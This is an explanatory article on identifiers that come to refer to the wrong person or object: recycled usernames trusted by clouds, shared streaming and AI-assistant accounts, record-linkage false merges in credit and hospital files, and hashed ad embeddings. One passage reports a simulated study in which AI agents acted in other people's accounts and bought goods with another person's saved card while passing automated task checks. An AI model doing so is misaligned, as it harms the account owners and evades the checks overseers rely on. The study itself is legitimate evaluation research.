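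To exploit an available username, an attacker must also know the name of the cloud identity that trusts it. To test how much an outsider could learn, Skverer searched GitHub's public workflow files over six months and found about 28,000 that requested tokens. He verified that roughly 10,000 of them used the tokens to reach one of the three big clouds. Developers are supposed to keep the identity's name in a private setting, but some write it directly into the public file.

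| Cloud | Trusted usernames free to register, among Astrix's customers | Public workflows found | Workflows that reveal the cloud identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 14% | 3,710 | 814 (22%) |
| Azure | 24% | 4,794 | 45 (1%) |
| Google Cloud | not given | 1,789 | 514 (29%) |

Azure had the larger share of free usernames, but its public workflows almost never revealed the identity, so AWS would probably have been the easier target for an outsider who relied on public files.

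Skverer also monitored the usernames behind these workflows and saw about 60 disappear each month. About 13% of the workflows revealed an identity, so he estimates that roughly eight cloud identities a month become open to anyone who reads public files. This assumes that owners who delete their accounts are as likely as other owners to have revealed an identity. If they are more likely, eight is too low. He also reports about 300 new workflows a day and converts this to a million a year. The correct figure is closer to 110,000, but the mistake doesn't affect the estimate of eight.

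Skverer describes no criminal use of this method. That may be why the contractor that screens reports for GitLab, a GitHub competitor with the same weakness, at first dismissed the attack as purely theoretical. GitLab reopened the report and released a first fix on 1 June 2026. GitHub, which had received its report in February 2025, released a fix on 28 May 2026 that adds a random identifier to the names in `sub`. HCP Terraform, a service for configuring cloud systems, had by then only added warnings for customers who rename their organisation.

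### Who should prevent it?

Google puts much of the responsibility on the departing owner. Its spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the risk came from customers forgetting to delete outside services when they shut down. The owner is most likely to know where it used the name, and Kaspersky notes that deleting a company's workspace at Slack or Notion is easy. This argument is convincing for the cloud permissions, because the company often still exists and can remove them.

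It is much less convincing for a failed startup. Few founders plan for closure, and former employees, whose tax records are in an HR system they never chose, have the most to lose. Ayrey points out that once they leave, they can no longer protect or remove that data. They probably won't hear that the domain has lapsed.

Parad blames the relying services for ignoring `sub` and for keeping data after a customer stops paying, when he thinks they should delete it. If they did, a new owner of the domain would find nothing. But immediate deletion would also hurt customers who miss a payment by accident, and the buyer who revived a defunct company within a week could do so only because its services had not yet deleted its data.

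The services can answer that they designed their systems around what issuers led them to expect. This argument is strong against Yahoo, which began recycling usernames after websites had spent years treating an email address as permanent. It is weaker against Google, which warns services in its documentation about relying on email addresses and offers an alternative. Services can also look for changes of ownership themselves. Ayrey suggested checking when a domain was last registered, according to Computing's *Vulnerability in Google’s OAuth System exposes millions to risk*, and PyPI, the main public library of Python software, now checks whether its users' email domains have expired.

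A single change by an issuer can protect everyone who relies on its names, although the issuer can fairly say that it doesn't know what other companies have stored under a name and that the buyer of a domain owns it. Before GitHub changed `sub`, each company using GitHub had to find its own forgotten permissions. Google is in a similar position with `hd`, since it knows when a second organisation has set up a workspace under an old domain and could give the two organisations different identifiers.

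## What does a system learn when several people share one account or device?

When a family shares a television account, the person it refers to changes whenever someone else picks up the remote, even though the account hasn't been reassigned. The account records everyone's activity under one name. In the mixture equation, the first factor, $P_t(e \mid z)$, is spread over the household, although in any one session nearly all of the probability may fall on the person watching. The system therefore lacks information about both who uses the account and which of them is using it now.

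### Why an averaged profile can fit nobody

Suppose a parent and a child use an account equally often and would rate three films as follows.

| | Parent | Child | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Thriller | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Nature documentary | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A system that ranks films by their average rating recommends the documentary, although the parent and the child would each like another film much more. If the child, who rates the cartoon 5, does 80% of the watching, and the parent rates it 1, its average rises to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1, or 4.2, and the system recommends cartoons to the parent. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise. The average is useful when the two watch together, because the documentary is then a sensible choice.

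Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2014), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, describe the same problem for a common type of recommender, which predicts the rating of film *j* by person *i* as

$$r_j \approx \langle u_i, v_j \rangle + z_i$$

Here $v_j$ lists the film's features, $u_i$ lists how much the person likes each feature, and $z_i$ is the person's tendency to rate everything high or low. If one feature measures how far a film is aimed at children, the child's weight on it is positive and the parent's is negative. A single profile fitted to both has a weight near zero, which describes somebody who doesn't care whether a film is for children, although both the parent and the child do.

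### Is the account shared, and by how many people?

Zhang and colleagues separate two people by first assigning each rated film to one of them at random. They then fit a profile to each group of films, move every film to whichever profile predicts its rating better, and repeat these two steps. In the example, if one group starts with slightly more of the child's ratings, its profile leans towards cartoons, and more of the child's ratings move to it in the next round.

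They tested the method on 272 real two-person households from a film-rating dataset, merging each pair's ratings and hiding who had given which. In 41% of the households, it separated the two people's ratings significantly better than it separated one person's ratings that had been randomly divided in two. It did worst when the two people had similar tastes, but a single profile also does the least harm in those households.

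The same method can test whether an account has more than one user. Two profiles always fit the ratings at least as well as one, so the test requires the improvement to exceed a threshold that depends on the number of ratings. Given one shared and one single-user account, the test ranked the shared one as more likely to be shared 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 98% for artificial pairs of Netflix users, but this overstates how well the method works. The researchers built those pairs from accounts that their method had already classified as single-user, and two random strangers probably differ more than two people who live together.

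At one setting, the test caught about 70% of the shared accounts, and 40% of the accounts it flagged had only one user. A third of the accounts it was tried on were shared. If only one in ten were shared, about three-quarters of the flagged accounts would have one user at the same error rates.

Estimating the number of users is harder still. Zhang and colleagues applied two statistical criteria to 54,390 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings each. One criterion classed 17,558 accounts (32%) as shared and the other only 4,072 (7%), and nobody knows the true number. The ratings on one account split into children's films, such as *Finding Nemo*, and dramas. The researchers suggest that a child and an adult shared it, but it could also belong to one adult who likes both. Ratings alone can't show which is right, because the method looks for separate tastes and one person can have several.

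More recent methods use the order in which people watch things. In *DisenReason*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier sequence models for assuming that every account has the same number of users. Their model converts an account's viewing history into a list of numbers and separates slow patterns, such as a lasting interest in health programmes, from short bursts. It combines these into a summary of the whole account, then extracts one hidden user from it. It subtracts that user and extracts another from what remains, repeating this until a new user closely resembles the previous one.

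Cheng and colleagues tested how well the model predicted the next video in viewing logs from 13,714 smart-TV accounts. For educational videos, the right answer was among its top five suggestions 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the best earlier model. The gain was larger, from 46.2 to 52.1, on a score that also rewards placing the right answer near the top. On artificial shared accounts made from Amazon data, the gains on both measures were only about 2% to 3%.

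These gains seem to come mostly from summarising the account well, and probably not from finding the right people. Cheng and colleagues plot the inferred number of users for ten accounts but don't compare it with the actual number. When they removed the subtraction step, which is meant to stop the model from finding the same person twice, the second score fell only from 52.1 to 51.4. When they replaced the summary of the whole account with the last video watched, the score fell to 33.4. An older shared-account model, π-Net, had the right video in its top five only 25% of the time, while ordinary sequence models that assume one user per account did so 44% to 55% of the time.

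### Who is using it now?

DisenReason averages its hidden users before making a prediction instead of trying to tell which one is present, so a parent and a child who share an account get the same suggestions at any given moment. Zhang and colleagues also avoid identifying the user, but they fill half of the list with the parent's likely favourites and half with the child's. In the real households, this list contained 14% more of the two people's highest-rated films than a list from a single profile. However, the separate profiles were about 14% worse at predicting ratings in general. A blend of separate and joint profiles improved on both measures.

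Time of day is a more direct clue to who is using an account. *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) describes a method by Wang and colleagues that assumes different people use a service at different times. It looks for different interests in each period and treats those interests as different users. *Reinforcement Learning-enhanced Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendation* (2022) describes another early method, which splits the history into pieces and judges from their similarity whether they belong to the same person.

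Suppose the child does 60% of the watching, and that 90% of the child's viewing and 20% of the parent's happens before seven in the evening. If someone turns on the television at five, the probability that it is the child is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.87$$

After seven it is about 16%. These estimates are good enough for choosing which films to show first, but they will be wrong for days when the routine changes, such as on a school holiday or when the parent is home ill.

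A voice-controlled device has better evidence of who is using it, because it can compare a voice with those of known household members. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021) measures how often a system accepts a guest as a household member and how often it mistakes a member for someone else or for a guest. Its baseline system's error rate rose with household size. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) adds that a system designed for a large population may do worse in a home, where all the recordings come from one device in one place.

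### Assistants that remember the wrong person

Confusing two people can do more harm in an AI assistant than in a film recommender, because assistants now keep notes about their users that can be much more personal. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It describes all of this as information about "you" and gives no guidance for people who share an account. That may be because OpenAI's terms prohibit account sharing, a rule noted in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

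Song and colleagues surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared a subscription to an AI service, most often ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 people. The accounts had about three users on average, and about a fifth of respondents didn't know how many people used theirs. Respondents most often shared with family members, but 8% shared with strangers. The survey covered only people who share, so it doesn't show how common sharing is.

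Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted to looking at other people's chats. Many therefore softened their wording, avoided personal questions or deleted chats afterwards. OpenAI warns that a saved memory created from a chat can remain after the user deletes the chat. Anyone using the account can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, and the answer may be about somebody else. A temporary chat creates no memories, so it is safer for a private question, but the user has to remember to open one.

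One interviewee who shared an account began prompts by giving their name and field of study, so that the assistant would personalise its answers to the right person. They had noticed a mathematician on the same account starting prompts with a self-introduction.

Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *AFA*, give the example of a grandmother who asks a shared voice assistant about her medication and gets an answer shaped by her grandson's earlier questions about games. To prevent this, they built an assistant that recognises the speaker and keeps a separate memory for each person. In tests with simulated users taking turns, their measure of whether a reply reflected the right person's profile rose from 35.7% without this separation to 61.3% with it. In a separate test, the speaker recognition made no mistakes in 50 recordings, but these came from only five synthetic voices. Recognition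 would be harder in a real family with similar voices and a television in the background.

A system can retrieve another person's information without acting on it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measured both in a simulated environment where AI agents used apps on behalf of 99 people and drew on one pooled memory of those people's logins. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the agent's memory search returned someone else's login. But one model used such a login in none of 60 runs when the notes in memory read like accounts of earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they read like facts about the current user.

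Misuse became common when the researchers removed the user's own login and presented another person's login as the user's. Seven models then acted in the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs. In one run, an agent bought the requested earbuds with another person's saved card and passed all nine automatic checks for the task, so a test that checked only whether the agent finished the job would have missed the error.

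Writing the owner's name into each note reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs, but caused a few tasks to fail when the memory was correct. So and colleagues found that a wrong owner's name largely restored the misuse, and they conclude that the name must come from an authenticated source. This makes the remedy hard to use on a shared household account, where the only authenticated name is the account holder's and automatic labels would attribute everyone's notes to that person.

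None of these figures is a rate for real homes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one person but came to involve others, in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. They found reports of one person's history affecting another's answers in households, care settings and vehicles, but they warn that their counts don't measure how often such problems occur in practice.

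### The privacy cost of telling people apart

A system that tells household members apart has to build a profile of each one, including people who never opened an account. Zhang and colleagues raised this privacy concern about their own method. Ratings alone can suggest that a child lives in the house, and a company could use that for advertising. Some families may share an account partly because the mixed ratings hide who lives there.

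This objection is more serious for voice assistants. Al-Ratrout and colleagues built one that assigns a new ID to any speaker whose voice it can't match. After each turn, a language model infers what it can about the speaker's age, values, preferences and "emotional triggers", and adds it to their profile. A neighbour who asks one question could therefore leave a voiceprint and the start of a personality profile. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how much extra identifying information such a system keeps, as well as how many mix-ups it prevents. They also recommend letting people inspect and correct what it attributes to them.

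The alternative is to let people identify themselves by choosing a profile. This gives them some control, and the system doesn't have to guess. But Zhang and colleagues note that viewers find login screens a nuisance, especially on a television without a keyboard, and that people keep sharing an account even when a service offers separate ones.

The person a profile refers to can also change. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), a study of streaming accounts designed for sharing, found that groups easily replaced one profile holder with another. One account had at least 16 users, most of whom had borrowed access from someone else. A profile in one person's name may therefore contain the viewing history of several people or of a former member.

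For films, it seems reasonable to do without hidden profiles. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the best ordinary sequence model had the right video in its top five 55% of the time, against 63% for DisenReason, and those 8 points are a modest sacrifice to avoid profiling a family's children. For an assistant that discusses medication, both a wrong guess and a secret profile could do real harm, so it should ask who is speaking before it uses anything personal. It doesn't need to ask every time. *AIM* (2026), a design for assistants with several users, marks each memory as private to one person or shared with everyone, so a household could share its Wi-Fi instructions while keeping each person's prescriptions private.

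## How do record-matching errors attach data to the wrong person or object?

A hospital or credit bureau can mix the data of two strangers when its software wrongly matches their records. Organisations need such software when their records share no reliable identifier. South Africa's public laboratories hold over 2 billion HIV-related test records, and Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* that about 85% of them lack a unique identifier.

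Entity resolution sorts records into groups, ideally one per person, and usually gives each group a number. The organisation that issues this number also relies on it as a proxy for the person. A *false merge* puts two people under one number, and a *false split* spreads one person over several numbers.

### Choosing which records to compare

A million records make about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to compare. The software therefore starts with *blocking*, comparing only records that have something in common, such as a birth year or a similar-sounding surname. *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues, 2019) reviews many ways to do this.

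Blocking can cause false splits that no later step repairs, because the software never compares records in different blocks. Lauren and colleagues give the example of two records for the same scientist, one under "Salomea Skłodowska" and the other under "Marie Curie", where neither the first names nor the surnames match.

Record matching can work well. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes a 1959 project that linked 34,138 birth records in British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. The project compared only couples whose surnames sounded alike, but it still found about 98.3% of the true matches, and only 0.7% of its links were wrong.

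### Scoring a pair

In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the method that most matching software still builds on. For each field, such as surname, it uses two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the chance that two records agree if they describe the same person. The second, *u*, is the chance that they agree if they describe different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to matching software from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes *m* as largely a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. The weight of a field is

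$$\log_2\frac{m}{u}\ \text{ if the records agree,}\qquad \log_2\frac{1-m}{1-u}\ \text{ if they disagree.}$$

Suppose a father and son have the same name and live at the same address, and a clinic has a record for each.

| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| Address | agrees | 0.90 | 0.001 | 9.8 |
| First name | agrees | 0.95 | 0.02 | 5.6 |
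| Birth year | disagrees | 0.98 | 0.02 | −5.6 |
| **Total** | | | | **16.3** |

Each point doubles the odds of a match, so a total of 16.3 multiplies them by about 83,000. The two records look like they belong to one person whose birth year was mistyped.

How convincing this is depends on the odds of a match before the comparison. If the clinic is linking two lists of the same 10,000 people, a random pair has a one in 10,000 chance of being a match. Splink includes this as a starting weight, here −13.3, which leaves a total of about 3 and a match probability of 89%. With 100,000 people on each list, the probability would be only 45%. Fellegi and Sunter's procedure has two thresholds, and a person reviews the pairs between them. The clinic's upper threshold therefore determines whether anyone reviews the father and son's records.

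The larger problem is that adding the weights assumes the fields are independent. A father and son may share a surname, an address and a first name because they are related, but adding the weights counts these as three separate, unlikely coincidences. Suppose that half of the pairs of different people at the same address share a surname, and that one in twenty of those that do also share a first name. The surname's weight then falls from 6.6 to 0.9 and the first name's from 5.6 to 4.2. This lowers the total to 9.4 and the match probability in the lists of 10,000 people from 89% to about 6%.

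Binette and Steorts describe a case among 5,395 reports of killings in El Salvador's civil war. Two reports give similar names, the same date of death and the same municipality. They could describe one victim, or a father and son. The matching date is weaker evidence than it seems, because relatives may have died in the same attack.

Statisticians can model the dependence between fields. Binette and Steorts cite a 2019 comparison in which this improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. A blunter remedy is to reject any pair of records that conflicts on an important field. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) tried this on restaurant records in *Entity Resolution in Practice*. Cluster purity, which measures how far each group contains only one restaurant, rose from 53% to 84%.

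Strict matching rules cause false splits, though. Under Georgia's "exact match" law, a typing error or a different spelling of a name could put a voter's registration on hold.

### Matching with language models

A language model can read two whole records and judge whether they describe the same thing. For this task, researchers usually report *F1*, which combines *precision*, the share of claimed matches that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true matches that the system finds.

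Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, tested models on records from sanctions lists and similar sources, which analysts had already paired and labelled. The rule-based matcher used by OpenSanctions, which compiles the data, had an F1 of 91.3%, while the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had 99.0%. The rule-based matcher's score is less impressive than it looks, because about 77% of the pairs were true matches and labelling every pair a match would have scored 87.0%.

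The results that Smith and colleagues report imply that the rule-based matcher wrongly accepted about 62% of the non-matching pairs, compared with about 4% for GPT-4o. In one of these errors, the rule-based matcher gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name but different ID numbers and fathers. OpenSanctions deliberately sets its threshold low so that analysts see every possible match, but a company that acted on these scores without a review would accuse many innocent people.

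Results on other data are lower. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained matchers on nine datasets of products, books and similar items, in 1,215 runs. Their best type of matcher averaged an F1 of 87.7. Larger models weren't always better. On one dataset, one type of matcher scored 97.6 with the smallest model and 85.0 with the largest. The test data contained more pairs of different items with the same title than the training data did, and the larger models relied too much on the title. A model that relies too much on names could similarly match a father's records to a son with the same name.

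### How one false link grows

Even an accurate matcher makes many errors in a large database. If it checks ten million pairs of records that don't belong together and wrongly accepts one in a thousand, it creates 10,000 false links. The number of such pairs grows roughly with the square of the population, while true matches grow only in proportion to it. Lauren and colleagues warn that the risk of merging different people therefore rises with population size.

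Software usually groups matching records in a way that makes each error worse. If record A matches B and B matches C, it puts all three together without comparing A and C. Pavani and colleagues at Walmart give the example of three records for restaurants called Sakura Sushi. The first has an address in Portland, the second has only the name, and the third has an address in Seattle. The second record contains nothing that conflicts with the other two, so it matches the first with a score of 0.91 and the third with 0.88, and the software merges the records of the two restaurants.

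If each restaurant already had 50 records, that one sparse record would create 2,500 false pairs between them. Better language models won't necessarily prevent this. Smith and colleagues' standard prompt told models not to treat missing data as evidence of a difference and to answer "match" unless they found a conflict. This is sensible advice for incomplete sanctions records, but a model that followed it would presumably accept both Sakura links.

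On a benchmark of five million records, Pavani and colleagues got an F1 of 0.667 when they linked each record only to its best match. When they chained the links instead, F1 fell to 0.002, because common values joined unrelated records into very large groups. But on a set of 1,879 bibliographic records, where the matcher rarely accepted a false pair, chaining raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885.

Their remedy compares up to three typical records from each group before merging the groups, and cancels the merge if any pair conflicts. This kept F1 at 0.667 on the large benchmark and gave 0.876 on the bibliographic records. But on a music dataset, F1 was 0.277 with the checked merges, compared with 0.540 without any merging of groups.

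Lauren and colleagues used the pattern of links instead. Their best method on the South African data keeps two dense groups of records apart if only one weak link joins them. On 6.9 million records, it reduced linkage error by 36.8% compared with simple chaining. But most of the improvement came from finding matches that chaining had missed. The rate of missed matches fell by 58.2%, while the share of false matches fell by only 17.5%.

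Relying on identifiers from another source can also spread errors. OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, uses ORCID numbers, which researchers register for themselves. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) estimates that the ORCID data is right about 95% of the time. Older versions of the matching software treated it as certain, and the errors in the other 5% "metastasized".

### When the matching runs again

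A group of matched records can change without any new data. Lauren and colleagues recommend methods that make some choices at random, so they ran each method five times on the same records. With the best method, 99.3% of groups stayed the same in every run. With another, 95.3% did. Fixing the random choices in advance prevents these differences between runs, but new records and better software will still change the groups.

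The effect on users depends on whether existing numbers are kept or replaced. PatentsView, a database of US patents, works out which patents belong to the same inventor. Until 2021, it generated new inventor numbers with every update and provided a table so researchers could follow an inventor from one update to the next. It now keeps the existing numbers and adds new patents to them.

OpenAlex replaced all its author numbers in 2023, which broke a dataset that linked researchers to their Twitter accounts (Leiden Madtrics, *An update on the Scholars on Twitter dataset*). The old numbers returned errors, so users could see that something was wrong. The dataset's creators later recovered 88% of the author numbers by matching names and publications. Another rewrite of OpenAlex also caused a visible failure. Iremonger (2025) reported in *Walden author IDs in works no longer match author IDs in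 authors* that the share of author numbers that could be matched between two OpenAlex tables had dropped from 98.9% to 30%.

A stable number is more convenient, but it can hide a change in who it refers to. In early 2026 OpenAlex split about 3.2 million author profiles that had each combined several people. If one of those people keeps the old number, a program that uses it will continue to work, even though the number now refers to one person instead of several.

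Suppose the clinic trains a model to predict missed appointments while the father and son share patient number 5012. The clinic later reruns its matching, which leaves 5012 with the son and gives the father a new number. The model's predictions for the son are now based partly on his father's behaviour, but the system raises no error because 5012 is still a valid number.

### Credit files and patient charts

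A credit bureau creates a *mixed file* when it puts one person's information in another's file. In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the information was an alert based on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion added the alert to a credit file whenever the consumer's first and last names matched a name on the list. It compared no other information, according to the ruling's summary as reproduced by the law firm Severson.

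With the weights in the earlier example, agreement on both names multiplies the odds of a match by about 4,500. That is far too little to identify someone when a bureau has files on some 200 million people, at most one of whom is the person on the list. Comparing birth dates would have ruled out most of the others.

Sergio Ramirez learned of the alert when a car salesman refused to sell him a car. He and his wife bought one in her name instead, according to the Federalist Society. He sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts, and a jury awarded each of them nearly $1,000 in damages and over $6,000 in punitive damages.

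In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only people who had suffered concrete harm could claim damages in federal court, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Supreme Court limits class standing in FCRA suit* (2021). According to JD Supra, TransUnion had sent businesses reports with the alert on 1,853 members of the group. The other 6,332 had the same error in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to any business, so they lost their claim. People in their position may therefore have to lose a loan or a car because of a false match before they can sue for damages in federal court.

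AAPC, an association for medical coders, calls a false split of hospital records a *duplicate* and a false merge an *overlay*. Industry experts have estimated that 8% to 12% of the records in an average US hospital system are duplicates. Overlays are harder to count because an overlay looks like one patient's long history, whereas staff can see when a patient has two charts.

A study of 12 US hospitals published in February 2026 compared inpatients who had duplicate records with similar patients who had only one. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that those with duplicates had nearly five times the odds of dying in hospital and 3.5 times the odds of needing intensive care. They also stayed 32% longer. In a BMJ Group press release (2026), the researchers suggest that staff may lose time moving between records or overlook important details.

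The study found an association, and duplicates probably don't explain all of the difference. A patient who arrives unconscious may be more likely both to get a second chart and to die, and matching patients on recorded characteristics may not fully correct for this. In an individual case, an overlay could be more dangerous than a duplicate. If the father takes a blood thinner and the son doesn't, a surgeon who reads their merged chart could make the wrong decision about either of them.

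### Identity switches in video

Software that tracks people or cars through a video has the same problem many times a second. It detects the objects in each frame and gives each one a track number, which should stay with that object. When two pedestrians cross paths, the software may swap their numbers, an error called an *identity switch*. Both tracks continue smoothly, so any system that uses them, for example to measure how long each person stayed in a shop, receives plausible but wrong data.

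A common metric, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), counts switches together with missed objects and false detections:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false detections} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{true object positions}}$$

ByteTrack, a tracker published in 2021, scored 80.3% on MOT17, a standard set of pedestrian videos. It made 2,196 identity switches among 564,228 true positions, so switches account for only about 0.4 of the 19.7 points it lost. Missed people account for about 14.8 points and false detections for about 4.5.

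MOTA also counts a switch only once, however long the track numbers stay wrong. Suppose two people appear in 100 frames each and exchange numbers halfway through. MOTA counts two errors in 200 positions and gives 99%. Another metric, IDF1, matches each track to one person for the whole video and gives 50%, because half of the positions then have the wrong identity. IDF1 is therefore more useful to anyone who attaches a history to a track number. ByteTrack scored 77.3% on IDF1. BoT-SORT, a tracker published the following year, scored 80.2%, although its MOTA of 80.5% was almost the same as ByteTrack's.

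### Undoing a merge

Many systems finish entity resolution by merging each group of matched records into one, with a single address, birth date and so on. If a system mistakenly merges a father's records with his son's and then deletes the originals, nobody can separate them, because the merged record doesn't show which person each value came from.

The safer design leaves every source record unchanged and stores the grouping separately, as dated links. It might look like this for the father and son.

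| Source record | Patient number | Linked from | Linked until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father's hospital admission | 5012 | March 2019 | – |
| Son's blood test | 5012 | June 2021 | September 2022 |
| Son's blood test | 7340 | September 2022 | – |

To undo the merge, the hospital ends one link and adds another. The dates also let it reconstruct what a doctor would have seen under number 5012 in January 2022 and find the decisions it should review. People Data Labs, a company that sells personal data, offers its customers a related feature. According to its *Persistent IDs* documentation, each new release includes information on how ID numbers have moved since the last one.

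It also helps to keep the links between individual records, along with each link's score. *Graph-based Active Learning for Entity Cluster Repair* (2024) describes a method that finds and removes wrong links in a stored network of matches, which divides the group of records they connected. The method doesn't look for groups that the software should have joined, so it repairs false merges but not false splits.

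A correction must also remain in place when the matching software runs again. PatentsView told inventors who reported errors that it could not apply manual fixes consistently across updates, and it planned an extra step to stop known errors from returning. The hospital would need to record that the father and son are different people and prevent the software from merging their records. Otherwise, the software could merge them again because the two share a name and address.

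Some effects remain after the hospital separates the records. A doctor may have written a note after reading both men's results, and that note doesn't properly belong in either man's record. A credit bureau can correct its own file, but the businesses that received the old report may have kept a copy or already refused a loan.

A trained model is even harder to correct. During training, each record slightly changes the model's parameters, and each change depends on the ones before it. The hospital therefore can't simply subtract the son's blood test afterwards, and moving the test to another patient number in the database doesn't change the model. The reliable fix is to retrain on the corrected records, either from scratch or from a copy of the model saved before the false merge. The hospital can use dated links to identify which models need retraining, if it also recorded when it took the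 training data for each one.

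## What happens to a trained model when its identifiers come to stand for other things?

Recommendation models store what they learn under identifiers for individual ads, films or products. Like the hospital's model that learned from two patients' merged records, a recommendation model can hold data about the wrong item. Companies replace ads much faster than people change phone numbers.

### Why unrelated ads share a row

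A label such as "ad 48,213" contains no information about the ad, so the model uses it to look up a row of numbers, called an *embedding*, in a table with one row for each ad. The numbers start out random. Each time someone sees the ad, training adjusts its row slightly, depending on whether the person clicked. Ads that appeal to similar people gradually get similar rows.

These tables can be far larger than the rest of the model. Meta (2026) writes that GEM, the central model behind its ads, has trillions of embedding parameters and only billions of other parameters. If a company gave each of a billion ads its own row of 64 numbers, at four bytes a number, the table would take 256 gigabytes. Many of the rows would also be of little use. *Farewell to Item IDs* points out that items appear and disappear so quickly that their embeddings are hard to train.

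Many systems therefore use *random hashing*, in which a fixed formula converts an ad's number into a row number. In a table of 1,000 rows, the formula might keep only the last three digits. Ads 48,213 and 7,213 then both use row 213, even if one is for running shoes and the other for life insurance. Training on clicks on either ad changes that row, so it mixes information about both, just as a television account shared by a parent and a child mixes their viewing habits.

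The row also passes from one ad to another over time. In Meta's ad system, new ads replace half of the original ones within six days. If ads leave at a constant rate, the hazard rate is about 11% a day, compared with estimates of 4% to 7% a year for US phone numbers. Each new ad gets its own number, but the formula sends it to a row that retired ads have already used. In the mixture equation, the row is the proxy *z* and the ads are the entities behind it, so hashing combines sharing with reassignment. A lookup never fails, because every row always contains values, whereas texts to a disconnected phone number fail for a while.

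### Choosing which ads share

If ads have to share rows, similar ads could share them. A *Semantic ID* is a short code computed from an ad's content, so that ads with similar pictures and text get similar codes. A model trained on images and text first turns the ad into a list of numbers, *v*. A second model has several *codebooks*, which are lists of typical values. It picks the closest entry in the first codebook, subtracts it, and picks the entry in the second codebook that is closest to what remains:

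$$c_1 = \arg\min_k \lVert v - e^{(1)}_k \rVert, \qquad r = v - e^{(1)}_{c_1}, \qquad c_2 = \arg\min_k \lVert r - e^{(2)}_k \rVert$$

Here $e^{(1)}_k$ is entry *k* of the first codebook, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the first two parts of the code.

Suppose a shoe ad's content is represented as (7.2, 2.9), although real lists are much longer. The closest entry in the first codebook is number 14, which is (8, 2). Subtracting that entry leaves (−0.8, 0.9), and the closest entry in the second codebook is number 3, which is (−1, 1), so the ad's code begins 14-3. If the advertiser retires this ad and uploads a new one for the same shoe, with content (7.1, 3.0), the new ad's code also begins 14-3.

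Meta's version gives the model rows for the beginnings of codes as well as for whole codes. Two ads whose codes share only the initial 14 therefore still share a row, and the new shoe ad starts with most or all of what the model learned from the old one. The row's referent has changed in the sense that a different ad now uses it, but this does little harm as long as people respond to the two ads similarly.

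### What the comparison found

In 2025 a team from Meta and Columbia University compared three schemes on a simplified version of Meta's ads model. The first gave every ad its own row, which is impractical at full scale but provided a baseline without sharing. The other two, random hashing and Semantic IDs, both put an average of three ads on each row, so they differed mainly in which ads shared a row. The team trained each model on four days of data, in a single chronological pass, and tested it on the first six hours of the next day.

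They measured accuracy with *normalised entropy*:

$$\text{NE} = \frac{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]}{-\left[q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)\right]}$$

The numerator is the model's average error, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a click and $y_i$ is 1 if the person clicked and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the error from always predicting the average click rate, $q$. Lower values are better, and a value of 1 means the model does no better than that constant guess.

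| Ads | Own row | Random hashing | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular (0.1% of ads, 25% of views) | 0.80101 | 0.80105 | 0.80108 |
| Middle (5.5% of ads, 50% of views) | 0.83583 | 0.83589 | 0.83580 |
| Least popular (94.4% of ads, 25% of views) | 0.83886 | 0.83904 | 0.83872 |
| New, absent from the training data | 0.83453 | 0.83524 | 0.83180 |
| All | 0.82645 | 0.82663 | 0.82621 |

On new ads, Semantic IDs had 0.41% lower normalised entropy than random hashing and 0.33% lower than separate rows. Meta treats an improvement of more than 0.02% as significant in its ads ranking.

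The first scheme gives a new ad an untrained row of random numbers, while hashing gives it a row trained on unrelated ads. For new ads, the random row did about 0.09% better.

Across all ads, however, hashing was only about 0.02% worse than separate rows. The model had plenty of other information, including each user's past activity, and four days is a short time for rows to switch to different ads. The larger gain from Semantic IDs on new ads comes from using the history of similar ads, which separate rows can't do either, so not all of the 0.41% should be attributed to reassignment.

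A second test examined more directly what happens to a row over time. The team retested each finished model on two parts of its own training data, the last six hours and a six-hour window about two days earlier. A model that trains in chronological order fits the latest data best, so the difference between the two scores shows how much it has lost on older ads. If ads leave at a constant rate, about a fifth would have left in those two days.

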